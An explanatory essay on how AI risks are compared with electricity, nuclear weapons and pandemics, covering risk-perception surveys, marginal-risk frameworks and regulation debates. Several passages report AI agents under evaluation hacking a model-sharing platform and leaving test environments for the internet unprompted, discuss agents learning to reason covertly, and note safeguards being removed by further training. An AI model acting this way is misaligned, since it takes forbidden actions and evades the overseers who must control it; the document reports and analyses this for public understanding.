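# Comparing AI risks with those of other technologies, and explaining them to the public

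## How people judge new risks, and what a comparison adds

Public discussion of the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) relies heavily on comparison. Some writers compare AI to electricity or web search and conclude that society will absorb it as it absorbed them. Others compare it to nuclear weapons, pandemics or a rival species and conclude that it poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Psychologists have studied since the 1970s how people judge hazards of this kind, and why a risk estimate that satisfies a plant's engineers can leave its neighbours as worried as before. Whether a comparison is accurate is a separate question from whether it helps people understand the risk, and a misleading comparison may be very easy to follow.

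### Three ways to compare

A swindler might telephone an elderly woman in a cloned copy of her grandson's voice and ask for money. A journalist can explain the danger by comparing it with the same trick without AI, in which the swindler imitates the grandson himself. This baseline comparison shows the marginal risk, which is the risk that AI adds beyond what existing tools already make possible. In an invented example, a gang without AI makes 1,000 calls a month and deceives 10 people. With cloned voices, it deceives 15 people per 1,000 calls, so AI adds 5 victims per 1,000 calls. But if the software also lets the gang make 10,000 calls a month, the monthly number of victims rises from 10 to 150, and AI adds 140. Both calculations use the same baseline, but the first counts harm per attempt and the second counts total harm. Quoting only the per-attempt figure leaves out the harm caused by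 the additional calls.

The journalist could instead compare the 150 victims with the number of people in the same city whose homes were burgled that month. This is a cross-risk comparison, which sets the size of an AI risk against that of a different hazard. It helps a reader who wants to know how large the problem is, or whether warning her parents is more urgent than buying a new lock. It doesn't show how much of the problem is due to AI, because the total would be the same if the gang had found its 150 victims with ordinary telephones.

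A third option is to explain that a cloned voice is like a forged signature, because both imitate a mark of identity that people rely on and that used to be hard to copy. Banks learned not to trust the signature alone, so families may need a second way to check who is calling. An analogy like this one claims that AI resembles something familiar in a stated respect, and draws a conclusion about AI from that resemblance. It helps a listener understand how the harm works, but not how common it is. A metaphor, such as calling the software a con man who never sleeps, suggests a likeness without arguing for it. Experiments are needed to find out whether such wording changes beliefs.

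Each of these descriptions also has a frame, which is the choice of what to stress and what to leave out. For example, "AI adds five victims per thousand calls" and "criminals with AI deceived 150 people last month" can both be true of the same gang.

### Why numbers do not settle the matter

People don't judge hazards by size alone, so better figures may not correct a misplaced fear. Many campaigners act as if they would. The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman, in *Divergent Reactions to Risk*, observes that efforts to raise awareness of climate change, opioids or AI all assume that voters would give these problems higher priority if they understood the possible damage. Efforts to calm fears of terrorism or nuclear power assume that voters would worry less if they understood the possible damage.

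In *Risk*, a guide to controversies written for a committee of the US National Research Council, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff argued instead that few controversies are only about the size of a risk. In many, the risk is a side issue, and people use it to argue about who gets the benefits and who holds political power. He added that people use the word "risk" in different senses, so they may disagree more about what risk is than about how large it is. In the fraud case, a critic could accept the figure of five extra victims per thousand calls and still object that a software company takes the profit while pensioners bear the losses, and a more precise estimate would not resolve that objection.

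Fischhoff had helped create the main body of evidence on what laypeople mean by risk. Researchers using its method, called the psychometric paradigm, ask people to rate many hazards on many scales and then look for patterns in the ratings. *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* describes a 1978 study in which Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and three co-authors asked people to rate 30 activities and technologies on nine characteristics: whether people take the risk voluntarily, how soon the effect follows, how well the people exposed know the risk, how well science knows it, how much control people have over it, how new it is, whether it is chronic or catastrophic, whether people regard it as common or dread it, and how severe the consequences are.

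Slovic, Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein compared four groups in *Rating the Risks* (1979): members of the League of Women Voters, students, members of a community service organisation called the Active Club, and experts. Participants ranked the 30 items by risk, gave the least risky a score of 10, and scored the others in proportion, so 200 meant twenty times as risky. League members and students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, and the Active Club ranked it eighth. The experts judged it much less risky than the lay groups did, but rated electric power, surgery, swimming and X-rays as riskier than the lay groups did.

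The researchers had technical estimates of annual deaths for 25 of the 30 items. The experts' risk judgements followed these estimates so closely that the experts seemed to treat risk and yearly deaths as the same thing. Lay people's judgements followed them only moderately, partly because lay people had disasters in mind. Almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power if the next year were a disastrous one, and more than a quarter expected at least 100,000. The official Reactor Safety Study had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, not counting people who die later, and that the odds against it in a given year were about two million to one.

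Disaster potential mattered for only a few of the hazards, however, and the nine characteristics accounted for much of the rest. Nuclear power scored at or near the bad extreme on all of them. Respondents rated X-rays, which also involve radiation, and non-nuclear electric power as more voluntary, more familiar, less catastrophic and less dreaded than nuclear power. The researchers could predict the risk judgements of League members and students almost perfectly from the ratings of dread and lethality and people's own estimates of deaths in normal and disastrous years. They could not do this for the experts, whose risk judgements were unrelated to any of the nine characteristics. Yet the experts had rated the characteristics much as everyone else did. They agreed that nuclear power was involuntary, unfamiliar and dreaded, but did not treat those qualities as part of its risk.

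Many of the nine ratings rose and fell together, so Slovic and his co-authors ran a factor analysis, a statistical procedure that looks for a few underlying dimensions behind many correlated measures. They found two dimensions. Dread is how catastrophic, uncontrollable and involuntary a hazard feels, and unknown risk is how new, unobservable and poorly understood it feels. Nuclear power is high on both, while X-rays and electric power are relatively familiar and less dreaded. A familiar hazard can still seem very risky, as motorcycles and handguns did to all the lay groups. Slovic's 1987 review in *Science*, *Perception of risk*, presented such research as an aid to policy. In it, he warned that well-intended policies may fail if policymakers do not understand how people think about risk.

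The two dimensions are a useful summary, but they are not entirely fixed. Researchers have repeatedly found a further factor, the number of people exposed. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) tested the nine measures on US perceptions of COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against each. Catastrophic impact, dread and fatality always grouped together, as did the measures of the public's ignorance and scientists' ignorance. Lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a third factor for half of the hazards. Many warnings about AI centre on loss of control, so a survey that treated control as part of dread might misdescribe what people fear about AI.

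### Where surveys place AI

AI is often placed near nuclear power on this map. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026), an analysis of Pew Research Center survey data, describes AI as typically high in novelty and low in perceived control, unlike familiar traffic hazards. This description is plausible, but it comes from theory, not from the Pew respondents, who did not rate AI's novelty or how much control they had over it. Most surveys measure related judgements, such as overall risk, likelihood or concern.

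The most detailed comparison of experts and the public is *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025; first version 2024). It surveyed 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts. Each person rated 15 statements drawn at random from a list of 71, such as "AI creates many jobs" and "AI considers humans as a threat". They judged how likely each development was within ten years, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it was, and whether it would be good or bad overall. The researchers converted the six-point answers to a scale from −100% to +100%. Average perceived risk was 34.7% among the public and 19.3% among the experts. The experts also thought the developments more likely (25.2% against 12.7%) and more useful (15.3% against −5.2%).

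In statistical models of the overall verdict, benefit counted about three times as much as risk for the experts and about twice as much for the public. Brauner and colleagues cite an earlier study by Lee and colleagues in which people with more education and more knowledge of ChatGPT tended to see AI as riskier. This suggests that the gap between experts and the public isn't simply due to the public knowing less.

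These results only loosely parallel the nuclear case, in which experts were calm and the public was anxious. The experts of 1979 could consult estimates of annual deaths, but no such estimates exist for most of the 71 statements. The averages also depend on which statements the researchers chose. The experts were a convenience sample, most of them working in Germany, and 11 of them claimed only basic knowledge of AI.

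A different panel was much more pessimistic. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) collected the judgements of 272 international experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. Each expert rated the severity and likelihood of risks in their own area. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which presents the results, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if organisations and governments carry on as they are. "Catastrophic" covered outcomes as different as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage and the collapse of democratic norms. Specialists may also rate their own subject as more dangerous than outsiders would. Even so, the German study does not show that AI experts in general see little to fear.

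Polls of the American public mostly compare AI with other dangers. In a survey that Zhang and Dafoe published in 2019, respondents rated 15 global risks for likelihood and impact (figures in GovAI's *Additional data analysis results*). Harmful consequences of AI tied with synthetic biology for the lowest likelihood, at 45%, and had the second-lowest impact. Four years later, YouGov asked US citizens how concerned they were about nine possible causes of human extinction. Two-thirds were at least somewhat concerned about nuclear weapons, and as many about world war. Just over half were concerned about pandemics, and a similar share about climate change. AI came fifth, just ahead of an act of God (42%).

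The form of a survey question has a large effect on how concerned the public appears to be about AI. *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, counted respondents who named AI among their top three causes of extinction. It used this measure instead of asking for a probability because many people would supply a number, sometimes a high one, even if they had never seen AI as an existential risk. Results also differ between questions about likelihood and questions about priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a poll of 3,008 registered US voters from May and June 2026. Of these, 27% called human extinction because of AI likely, and 6% placed AI among their two most important issues. A campaigner and an opponent could therefore quote the same poll to support opposite claims about whether the public is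 alarmed.

### What "overemphasis" can mean

People who complain that AI risk receives too much emphasis may mean that concern exceeds what the expected harm warrants, where expected harm is the probability of an event multiplied by the damage it would do. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) starts from the more general question of why some risks that technical experts assess as relatively minor provoke strong public concern. A critic who makes this complaint about warnings of extinction needs a probability, but there are no past cases from which to calculate one. A one-in-a-thousand chance of an event that kills 8 billion people has an expected toll of 8 million deaths, while a one-in-a-million chance has an expected toll of 8,000. Two people who disagree only about which of these probabilities is right will therefore differ a thousandfold over how much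 concern is reasonable.

Others mean that one AI harm, usually extinction, gets more attention than the rest. This could be true even if people worried too little about AI as a whole. It is hard to establish because experts have no agreed ranking of the harms. When *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* asked its whole panel to choose the three risks that concerned them most for 2025 to 2030, the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, drew only 26.8%. Concentration of power followed with 23.5% and disinformation with 22.1%. A University of Zurich study found that the public was more concerned about immediate harms than about extinction.

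The complaint may also be that AI gets more concern than other hazards do. The polls offer little support for this among the American public, since fewer people fear extinction from AI than from nuclear weapons, and very few treat AI as a voting issue. The complaint might still hold for newspapers, charitable funders or legislators, whose attention the polls do not measure.

There are four competing views on how to explain AI risk to non-experts. Some people regard AI as an ordinary technology, and would compare it with electricity or the web and ask what AI adds to each harm. Others compare AI with nuclear weapons and pandemics, because they think people best understand a possible catastrophe, and the case for preventing it, through catastrophes they already take seriously. A third group would explain AI as a new kind of agent, because they think familiar technologies and hazards are both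 poor guides to a system that may pursue its own goals. A fourth group would start with present harms, such as bias, fraud and lost jobs. They argue that people can judge these against their own experience and that governments can act on them now.

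## The case for comparing AI with ordinary technologies

People who regard AI as an ordinary technology usually think it can cause harm. They also think that societies have absorbed powerful technologies before, often badly at first, and that this history is the best available guide to AI. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the fullest statement of this view. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. They reject both hopeful and fearful accounts that treat AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent.

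### A description, a prediction and a prescription

Narayanan and Kapoor use the phrase "AI is normal technology" to describe today's AI, predict its foreseeable future and prescribe how to treat it. They describe AI as a tool that people can control. They predict that its largest economic and social effects will take decades, and that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI. They recommend policies that help society withstand harm, and argue that people can keep control of AI without drastic intervention or a technical breakthrough.

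A reader can accept one part without the others. The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, asked whether AI is normal. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, he accepted their forecast that AI will affect jobs slowly but considered its dangers abnormal because even its developers do not know about some of them.

The word "normal" has caused misunderstandings. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor explained that they did not mean mundane or predictable, and that they would ideally have called their original essay "AI as Technology". They noted that the spread of AI companions had surprised most observers, while the widely predicted manipulation of elections by AI had not happened.

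Supporters of the comparison also disagree about how large AI's effects will be. The think tank ITIF doubted in *AI is much more evolutionary than revolutionary* (2025) that AI would match even electricity, which brought lighting, refrigerators and telecommunications. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more, writing in *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* (2026) that AI will "only" be as impactful as the Industrial Revolution. People who hear that AI is like electricity therefore learn little about the scale of its effects unless the speaker explains how the two are alike.

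### Why the effects arrive slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor base their prediction on a distinction between four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Innovation turns a method into products and applications. Adoption is the decision to use a product, and diffusion is the spread of its use through society, which can happen only as fast as organisations and institutions adapt. In Narayanan's slides for the World Bank, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, the language model is the invention and an AI code editor is a product built on it. Early adopters use AI to make simple apps, and larger changes in how people use software come later.

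Narayanan and Kapoor's main example of the delay is electricity, a history they take from the economic historian Paul David. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electric dynamos were widespread but had little effect on productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from electrifying their plants until they rearranged whole factories around production lines, gave workers more autonomy and changed how they hired and trained them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect firms to need a similar period of experiment with AI.

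They add that fast progress in one domain may not carry over to another. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and surpassed every human player within hours. Self-driving cars also improved through practice and correction, but developing them took more than two decades because safety limited how quickly developers could expand each round of practice on real roads. Exam results can also mislead. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% on the bar exam, but the exam tests legal knowledge more than the practical skills of a lawyer.

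The history of electrification is better evidence about jobs than about attacks. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledge that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for any organisation to adopt a technology. For misuse, they rely on a separate argument about resilience, a system's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. When the internet let malicious programs spread by themselves, governments did not restrict access to computers. Companies paid people to report flaws, automated their software testing and improved how they issued fixes. The US government did try to restrict encryption, on the grounds that it would help criminals. Courts and later administrations undid most of the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

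Kapoor and Narayanan also give less favourable examples. Teenagers brought down leading shopping sites and search engines before defences caught up. Terrorist attacks with dynamite led to an expansion of government surveillance. They expect that AI could again give attackers an advantage, and say that schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk. They claim that strengthening the defences of such places costs less than controlling access to the technology, and also works against attackers who don't use AI.

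### Marginal risk in six steps

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) had already set out a six-step procedure for assessing what risk AI adds. They designed it in early 2024 for a narrow dispute over whether companies should let anyone download their models' weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. By May, *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening on Openness, had presented the six steps to a wider group of researchers and developers.

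Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a downloadable model will help criminals attack hospitals. She first specifies the threat, including who the attackers are, what skills they have and how they would use the model. She can test whether an untrained criminal could use the model to find a flaw in a hospital's booking system, whereas "AI could help hackers" is too vague to test. She then estimates the existing risk, meaning what this criminal could do without the model. He could already use free programs, which, as Kapoor and Narayanan pointed out in May 2026, have for years found software flaws on a scale that no unaided person could match. Third, she lists the hospital's existing defences, such as regular software updates.

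Next, she looks for evidence of what the model adds, ideally by comparing similar people who attempt the same task with and without it. She also asks how hard it would be to defend against the additional risk. The hospital could use the same model to find its own flaws first, but if it has only two IT staff, they may not have time to fix them. Finally, she states her assumptions and uncertainties, for example that the criminal has no training and that next year's model will not be much better.

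Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to earlier research on misuse, including cyberattacks and bioweapons. They found too little evidence to establish how much risk open models add to that of older technologies. They also found that some disagreements arose because studies had covered different steps and made different assumptions. The added risk may be large or small, so the lack of evidence is not a reason for reassurance.

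### A trial with novices

Biology is a good test case because, by early 2026, leading AI models had outperformed experts on written benchmarks of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. These benchmarks do not measure hands-on skill, or whether a beginner can get useful advice from a model during a long, messy task. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial that examined this with 153 novices. Some had access to language models, and the others had only the internet. All attempted the kind of laboratory tasks that serve legitimate research but could also help someone do harm. The researchers registered their plans in advance, and independent adjudicators assessed the results.

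In the language-model group, 5.2% of participants completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group. Each group had about 76 people, so the difference was four people versus five, which could easily be due to chance. Almost everyone failed, so this measure could not have shown a moderate benefit from using the language model.

The researchers also pooled the results of the individual tasks and estimated that access to language models made success in a typical task 1.4 times as likely. If 20 in 100 people succeeded with the internet alone, 28 in 100 would succeed with a model. But the 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 15 to 52 in 100. The uncertainty grows when a project requires several tasks. If someone has to succeed at three, and the same ratio applies to each independently, the chance of succeeding at all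 three would be 2.7 times as high on the central estimate, but anywhere from 0.4 to 18 times as high across the interval.

The trial is therefore good evidence against the claim that mid-2025 models turned most novices into competent laboratory workers. But it cannot rule out a smaller improvement that would still matter for security. It also did not test whether models help trained biologists, or how much help novices would get from later models, which may give better advice to users with more practice in asking for it. Anyone who cites the result should mention that the models date from mid-2025, because the February 2026 publication date makes them sound newer.

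The result does fit Kapoor and Narayanan's argument that a biological attack depends on materials, equipment and practical know-how as well as information. They conclude that governments can act on those other requirements now, for instance by screening orders for synthetic biology products, however much AI models turn out to help attackers.

### What the authors revised in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident challenged the normal-technology view, because Narayanan and Kapoor had written in their 2025 guide that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) accepted that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, and had been too confident that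 companies would take basic precautions. They also accepted that they had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in a single field such as cybersecurity, because they had underplayed how uneven its abilities are.

This last admission weakens one of their earlier comparisons. In May they asked whether language models called for extraordinary measures, given that society had already absorbed "superhuman" tools for finding software flaws. By September they thought agents might soon make cyberattacks widespread, and that the evidence justified urgent action.

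They kept most of the framework. They think the incidents were mainly security failures, and that known methods of controlling agents would have prevented the July attack. They do not think these methods will be enough for more capable agents without further investment. They want policymakers to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do, and favour standards for how the companies organise their safety work.

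Kapoor and Narayanan also see support for what they call the continuity hypothesis, because the agents' bad behaviour became public while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done. This support is weaker than it may seem, because someone who expects agents to become very dangerous would also expect the first ones to be clumsy. The disagreement is about later agents, which many people in the AI safety community expect to learn to reason covertly. People would then discover fewer failures in time to correct them.

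### Moving baselines, small additions and unprompted agents

Even a careful baseline comparison can miss a large change if the baseline keeps moving. Suppose each new model makes a certain crime 20% more likely to succeed than the previous model did. A company that compares each release only with the one before will report a modest increase every time, but after eight releases the crime will be more than four times as likely to succeed.

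The choice of alternative matters in the same way. A policy brief by Bommasani, Kapoor and others, which the Columbia proceedings summarise, recommends comparing open models either with closed models or with older technologies. If attackers can already get help from a closed model, an equally capable open one may add little. Yet both could let attackers do much more than they could before language models existed. An analyst can solve this by fixing the baseline at a stated date and reporting both comparisons, because a company deciding whether to release a model needs to know what that model adds, while a government planning its defences needs to know the total added since the baseline.

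The six steps begin with a single threat, so they are harder to apply to harm that builds up from many small contributions. In *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of chatbots, which send far fewer readers to news sites than search engines do and so speed up the decline of traditional journalism. The wider consequences may not be apparent for a long time. They call such gradual erosion "accumulative risk", a term borrowed from Atoosa Kasirzadeh. They see it as a further reason to invest in resilience, because they think AI amplifies weaknesses that societies already have. That is a reasonable policy response, but an analyst who asked only what each chatbot adds would still miss the decline, and would need to track the condition of journalism as a whole.

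An agent that attacks without instructions may have no earlier counterpart. In the hospital example, the analyst could ask what the criminal would have done without the model, but no criminal is involved when an agent acts on its own. Paul Christiano (2026) argues in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that the July hack followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. In Cybernews' *We think we've seen tech revolutions before* (2026), the Oxford researcher Brianna Rosen calls past technological revolutions poor guides to AI's speed and scale, and warns that such comparisons create a false sense of security.

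*p(Doom) Is Stupid* (Breakthrough Journal, 2026) replies to this objection that software does not need motives to do terrible damage, and that new risks usually look more like old ones than people acknowledge. Computer worms are a partial precedent for unprompted agents, since a worm also spreads to machines that its author never chose. But a worm repeats fixed instructions, whereas an agent can try something else when its first approach fails. The precedent is therefore more useful for choosing defences, many of which work against any intruder, than for estimating how much damage agents might do.

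A more general objection is that slow change does not make AI an ordinary technology. *AI is not normal technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this puts AI in the same class as earlier inventions. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, interprets the essay as predicting systems that think much as humans do, and asks how anyone can call such systems normal. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in their guide that their core thesis is quite weak: a long causal chain separates AI's abilities from its effects on society, and people can intervene at many points along it. This version is easier to defend but supports fewer conclusions. It is a good reason to study how people use AI, but not to expect that AI will do no more damage than electricity did.

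### The same comparison as an argument for regulation

People who want stricter rules for AI also compare it with ordinary products, arguing that if AI is a technology like any other, its makers should meet safety rules like those for aircraft, medicines or food. In the United States and many other countries, a company needs a regulator's approval before selling a new medicine or putting a new model of airliner into passenger service. *Why is AI so unregulated*, a blog post, asks whether AI shouldn't be regulated at least as strictly as the medicine paroxetine, and mentions that AI has occasionally encouraged children to kill themselves.

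The medicine comparison works best for an AI product with a defined use. A drug company tests a stated dose for a stated condition, and the regulator can weigh the benefits against the side effects. An AI model for general use has no defined set of uses. Narayanan and Kapoor made this point in a 2024 essay, which they summarise in *At a glance*. They compared trying to make a model that nobody can misuse to trying to make a computer that nobody can use for bad things.

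Aircraft are a closer match for AI agents that cause damage by themselves. When an aircraft fails, investigators can look for faults in its design and in the company that built it, even if nobody committed a crime. Kapoor and Narayanan's proposals on liability and company standards follow similar reasoning, although they do not call for approval before release.

They regard licences for AI models as an extraordinary intervention. Their May essay named three features that make a measure more extraordinary: it restricts people before anyone has demonstrated harm, it burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and it bypasses the normal processes of government. The approval of medicines clearly has the first feature, yet it has been routine for decades. So a person can agree that AI is a normal technology and still want regulators to approve it before release. The disagreement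 is about which normal technology AI most resembles. A review in the online legal journal Jotwell also observes that the normal-technology argument does not extend to laws on harms from existing AI, such as deepfakes and lost jobs.

The best-known comparison with food comes from the physicist Max Tegmark, who says AI is less regulated in the US than a sandwich shop. Lionel Levine made a similar claim about New York in *We regulate taco carts more than artificial intelligence* (2025), a commentary for the Times Union. He pointed out that a taco seller there needs a licence, a food safety course and a health department inspection before opening.

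This is fair as a claim about permission to start trading, because no general US federal rule requires an inspector to approve an AI model before its release. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan could not point to any concrete federal action even on transparency and auditing, which people on both sides of the debate support.

The claim is misleading about how much law applies to AI. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that US state lawmakers introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150. The bills cover subjects as different as deepfakes, biased decision-making systems and rogue AI, so the total is a poor measure of how strictly any one company is regulated. General laws against fraud and discrimination also apply to people who use AI.

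The claim is harder to make about the EU, whose AI Act contains rules on reporting serious incidents. OpenAI disclosed its July incident to the EU's AI Office, although it is uncertain how far the Act requires such reports, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*. A more accurate comparison would be that a taco seller in New York must pass an inspection before opening, while US federal law does not generally require an inspection before a company releases an AI model.

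## The case for comparing AI with nuclear weapons and pandemics

In May 2023, the non-profit Center for AI Safety published the *Statement on AI Risk*, which became the best-known comparison of AI with older catastrophes. In its single sentence, the signers said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale ...". They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The organisers thought that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks of AI, and wanted to show how many experts shared that concern.

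### A claim about priority

The word "alongside" refers only to priority. A government can rank flood defences alongside the fight against organised crime without believing that the two are otherwise similar. Similarly, a person signing the statement only had to think that the danger from AI deserved a comparable effort, not that AI works like a bomb or a virus, or that it is as likely as either to kill people.

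Paraphrases of the statement from the same day went further. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War". Roose (2023) wrote in the New York Times article *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that the signers wanted society to consider AI a risk "on a par with pandemics and nuclear wars". Readers could easily take both phrases as comparisons of how large the risks are, although the statement contains no estimate for any of the three.

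People who favour the comparison think electricity and the web are misleading guides to when society must act. Society could electrify its factories badly, learn from its mistakes and try again, but it would have to prevent a nuclear war before it started. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the organisation behind the statement, said in the press release that people needed to have the conversations nuclear scientists were having before the atomic bomb existed. He added that the world had successfully cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war, and that the same effort was needed for AI. In Foreign Policy, Chakravorti (2026) argued that AI should be compared with nuclear weapons instead of electrification, because both created risks for whole systems, required coordination, and had early years of brinkmanship and inadequate institutions.

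### What Altman, Amodei and Musk have compared

Altman mainly uses nuclear history to describe the institutions he wants. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) reports that he has suggested an AI equivalent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates American nuclear plants. According to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), he and others at OpenAI have also called for an international agency on the scale of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The case for such an agency depends on AI having effects that cross borders and leaving something inspectors can check, but not on AI being as destructive as a bomb.

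At Davos in January 2026, Amodei likened letting Nvidia make AI chips for China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", as reported in Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026). In June, he wrote in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful models may soon "look less like airplanes or automobiles and more like weaponizable nuclear materials", a line quoted in Barron's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Compares AI Risks to Nuclear Weapons, Proposes Safeguards*. "Materials" is a better choice than "weapons", because uranium can fuel a power station as well as a bomb. Amodei concluded that the government should have the legal power to block dangerous releases.

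Klyman and Piliero quote Elon Musk as calling AI a "significantly higher risk" than nuclear weapons. This claim compares the size of the two risks, so checking it would require an estimate of each. A reader can accept Altman's argument for inspections and still reject Musk's ranking.

People also distrust these warnings because they come from people who sell AI. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that the June essay would renew accusations that Anthropic wanted rules to protect its dominance, or was using frightening scenarios as marketing. By September, Musk himself was calling the companies' appeals for regulation a psychological operation, according to World Journal's *AI可能殺光所有人類、美中競賽不能停？*, a Chinese-language summary of a Guardian fact check. Bengio replied that companies preparing to go public have no interest in slowing down. A self-interested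 warning can still be true, but the executives' motives are a good reason to look for independent evidence.

### What a pandemic adds

A pandemic illustrates how harm can spread better than a nuclear weapon does. A warhead destroys one place, and normally only after someone launches it. An outbreak can start with an accident that nobody notices, then spread across borders as the pathogen copies itself. If the number of cases doubles every week, one case becomes about a thousand in ten weeks, so a government that waits for clear evidence faces a much larger problem. This comparison helps explain why some people fear software that could copy itself from one computer to another.

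Comparing AI with pandemics shifts attention from deterring an enemy to preparing for an event that nobody wants. Hendrycks pointed out that the public was not thinking about pandemics before COVID-19, and argued that it was not too early to set up institutions for AI. Klyman and Piliero would require AI companies to assess the risks of advanced systems in secure facilities before release, much as laboratories must do for research that could make pathogens deadlier.

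But most people who hear "pandemic" will think of COVID-19, which killed millions but did not come close to causing extinction. They may picture a smaller disaster than the signers had in mind, one from which society recovers. They may also think of AI as something that arises in nature, with no company to hold responsible. AI companies profit from spreading their products to as many people as possible, whereas nobody profits from spreading a virus that way.

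### How far AI resembles a nuclear weapon

Researchers have drawn the nuclear comparison in much more detail than slogans do. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 scholarly works that explicitly use nuclear history to draw lessons for governing AI. But a lay reader who hears only that AI is like the bomb can't tell which properties the two share, and may assume that they share all of them. Finding out how many readers assume this takes experiments, such as one whose warning text likened AI to nuclear weapons.

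Nuclear weapons and advanced AI both depend on scarce physical inputs. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium. Klyman and Piliero point out that an advanced AI model needs specialised chips, and that the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's computing power. However, governments can track nuclear material much more closely than the components of AI, according to a *Foreign Affairs* article of September 2026 that the Azerbaijani news site Minval published in Russian translation. An inspector who counts chips may learn who can train a powerful model, but not what the model can do or where its copies are. The comparison might therefore lead readers to believe, wrongly, that inspectors could find a dangerous AI as they would find an enrichment plant.

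The most important difference between AI and nuclear weapons is probably that AI models can be easily copied. Other countries can easily notice a shipment of reactors or centrifuges, but once a developer releases a model openly, anyone can download it. Klyman and Piliero add that users can cheaply remove the model's safeguards by training it further on dangerous data. South Africa built six nuclear warheads and later dismantled them, but no government could delete every copy of a downloaded model. Someone who thinks of AI as similar to warheads would therefore expect too much from a treaty signed after a model's release.

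States built nuclear weapons and still control them, whereas companies build most AI. By Klyman and Piliero's count, firms produced 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments produced two. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, compares the American president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons with the power of an AI company's head to release a model. She thinks the comparison makes clear the danger of relying on one person. But voters elect the president, Congress can impeach him, and officers can refuse an illegal order to launch, while the head of an AI company answers to investors. Elected governments do not already control powerful AI, so unlike with nuclear weapons, they need to do more than agree with one another.

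AI also has a wider range of uses than nuclear weapons. The technology writer Siegler objects that a nuclear weapon has one purpose, or perhaps two if deterrence counts. Nuclear technology has peaceful uses, but governments can separate these from weapons work fairly well because a power station can run without bomb-grade uranium. By contrast, an AI system that helps a chemist design a drug could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. People who think of AI as a weapon may assume that they would lose little if governments banned it, or that regulators could ban military AI and leave civilian AI alone.

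Hiroshima and Nagasaki showed what nuclear weapons do, but AI has not caused mass deaths. In several recent incidents, models at several companies left their test environments and reached the internet without permission. The *Foreign Affairs* article describes these incidents as remote from most people's lives and doubts that they can sustain the political pressure needed for lasting oversight. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who advise on AI risk, expect a deadly accident to come before any emergency deal between the United States and China. In an interview with Shapira, *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, they imagined 93 million people losing power for a month and two million dying. This is only a scenario, but the nuclear comparison can make it seem that someone has already measured AI's destructive power, as physicists measured the bomb's.

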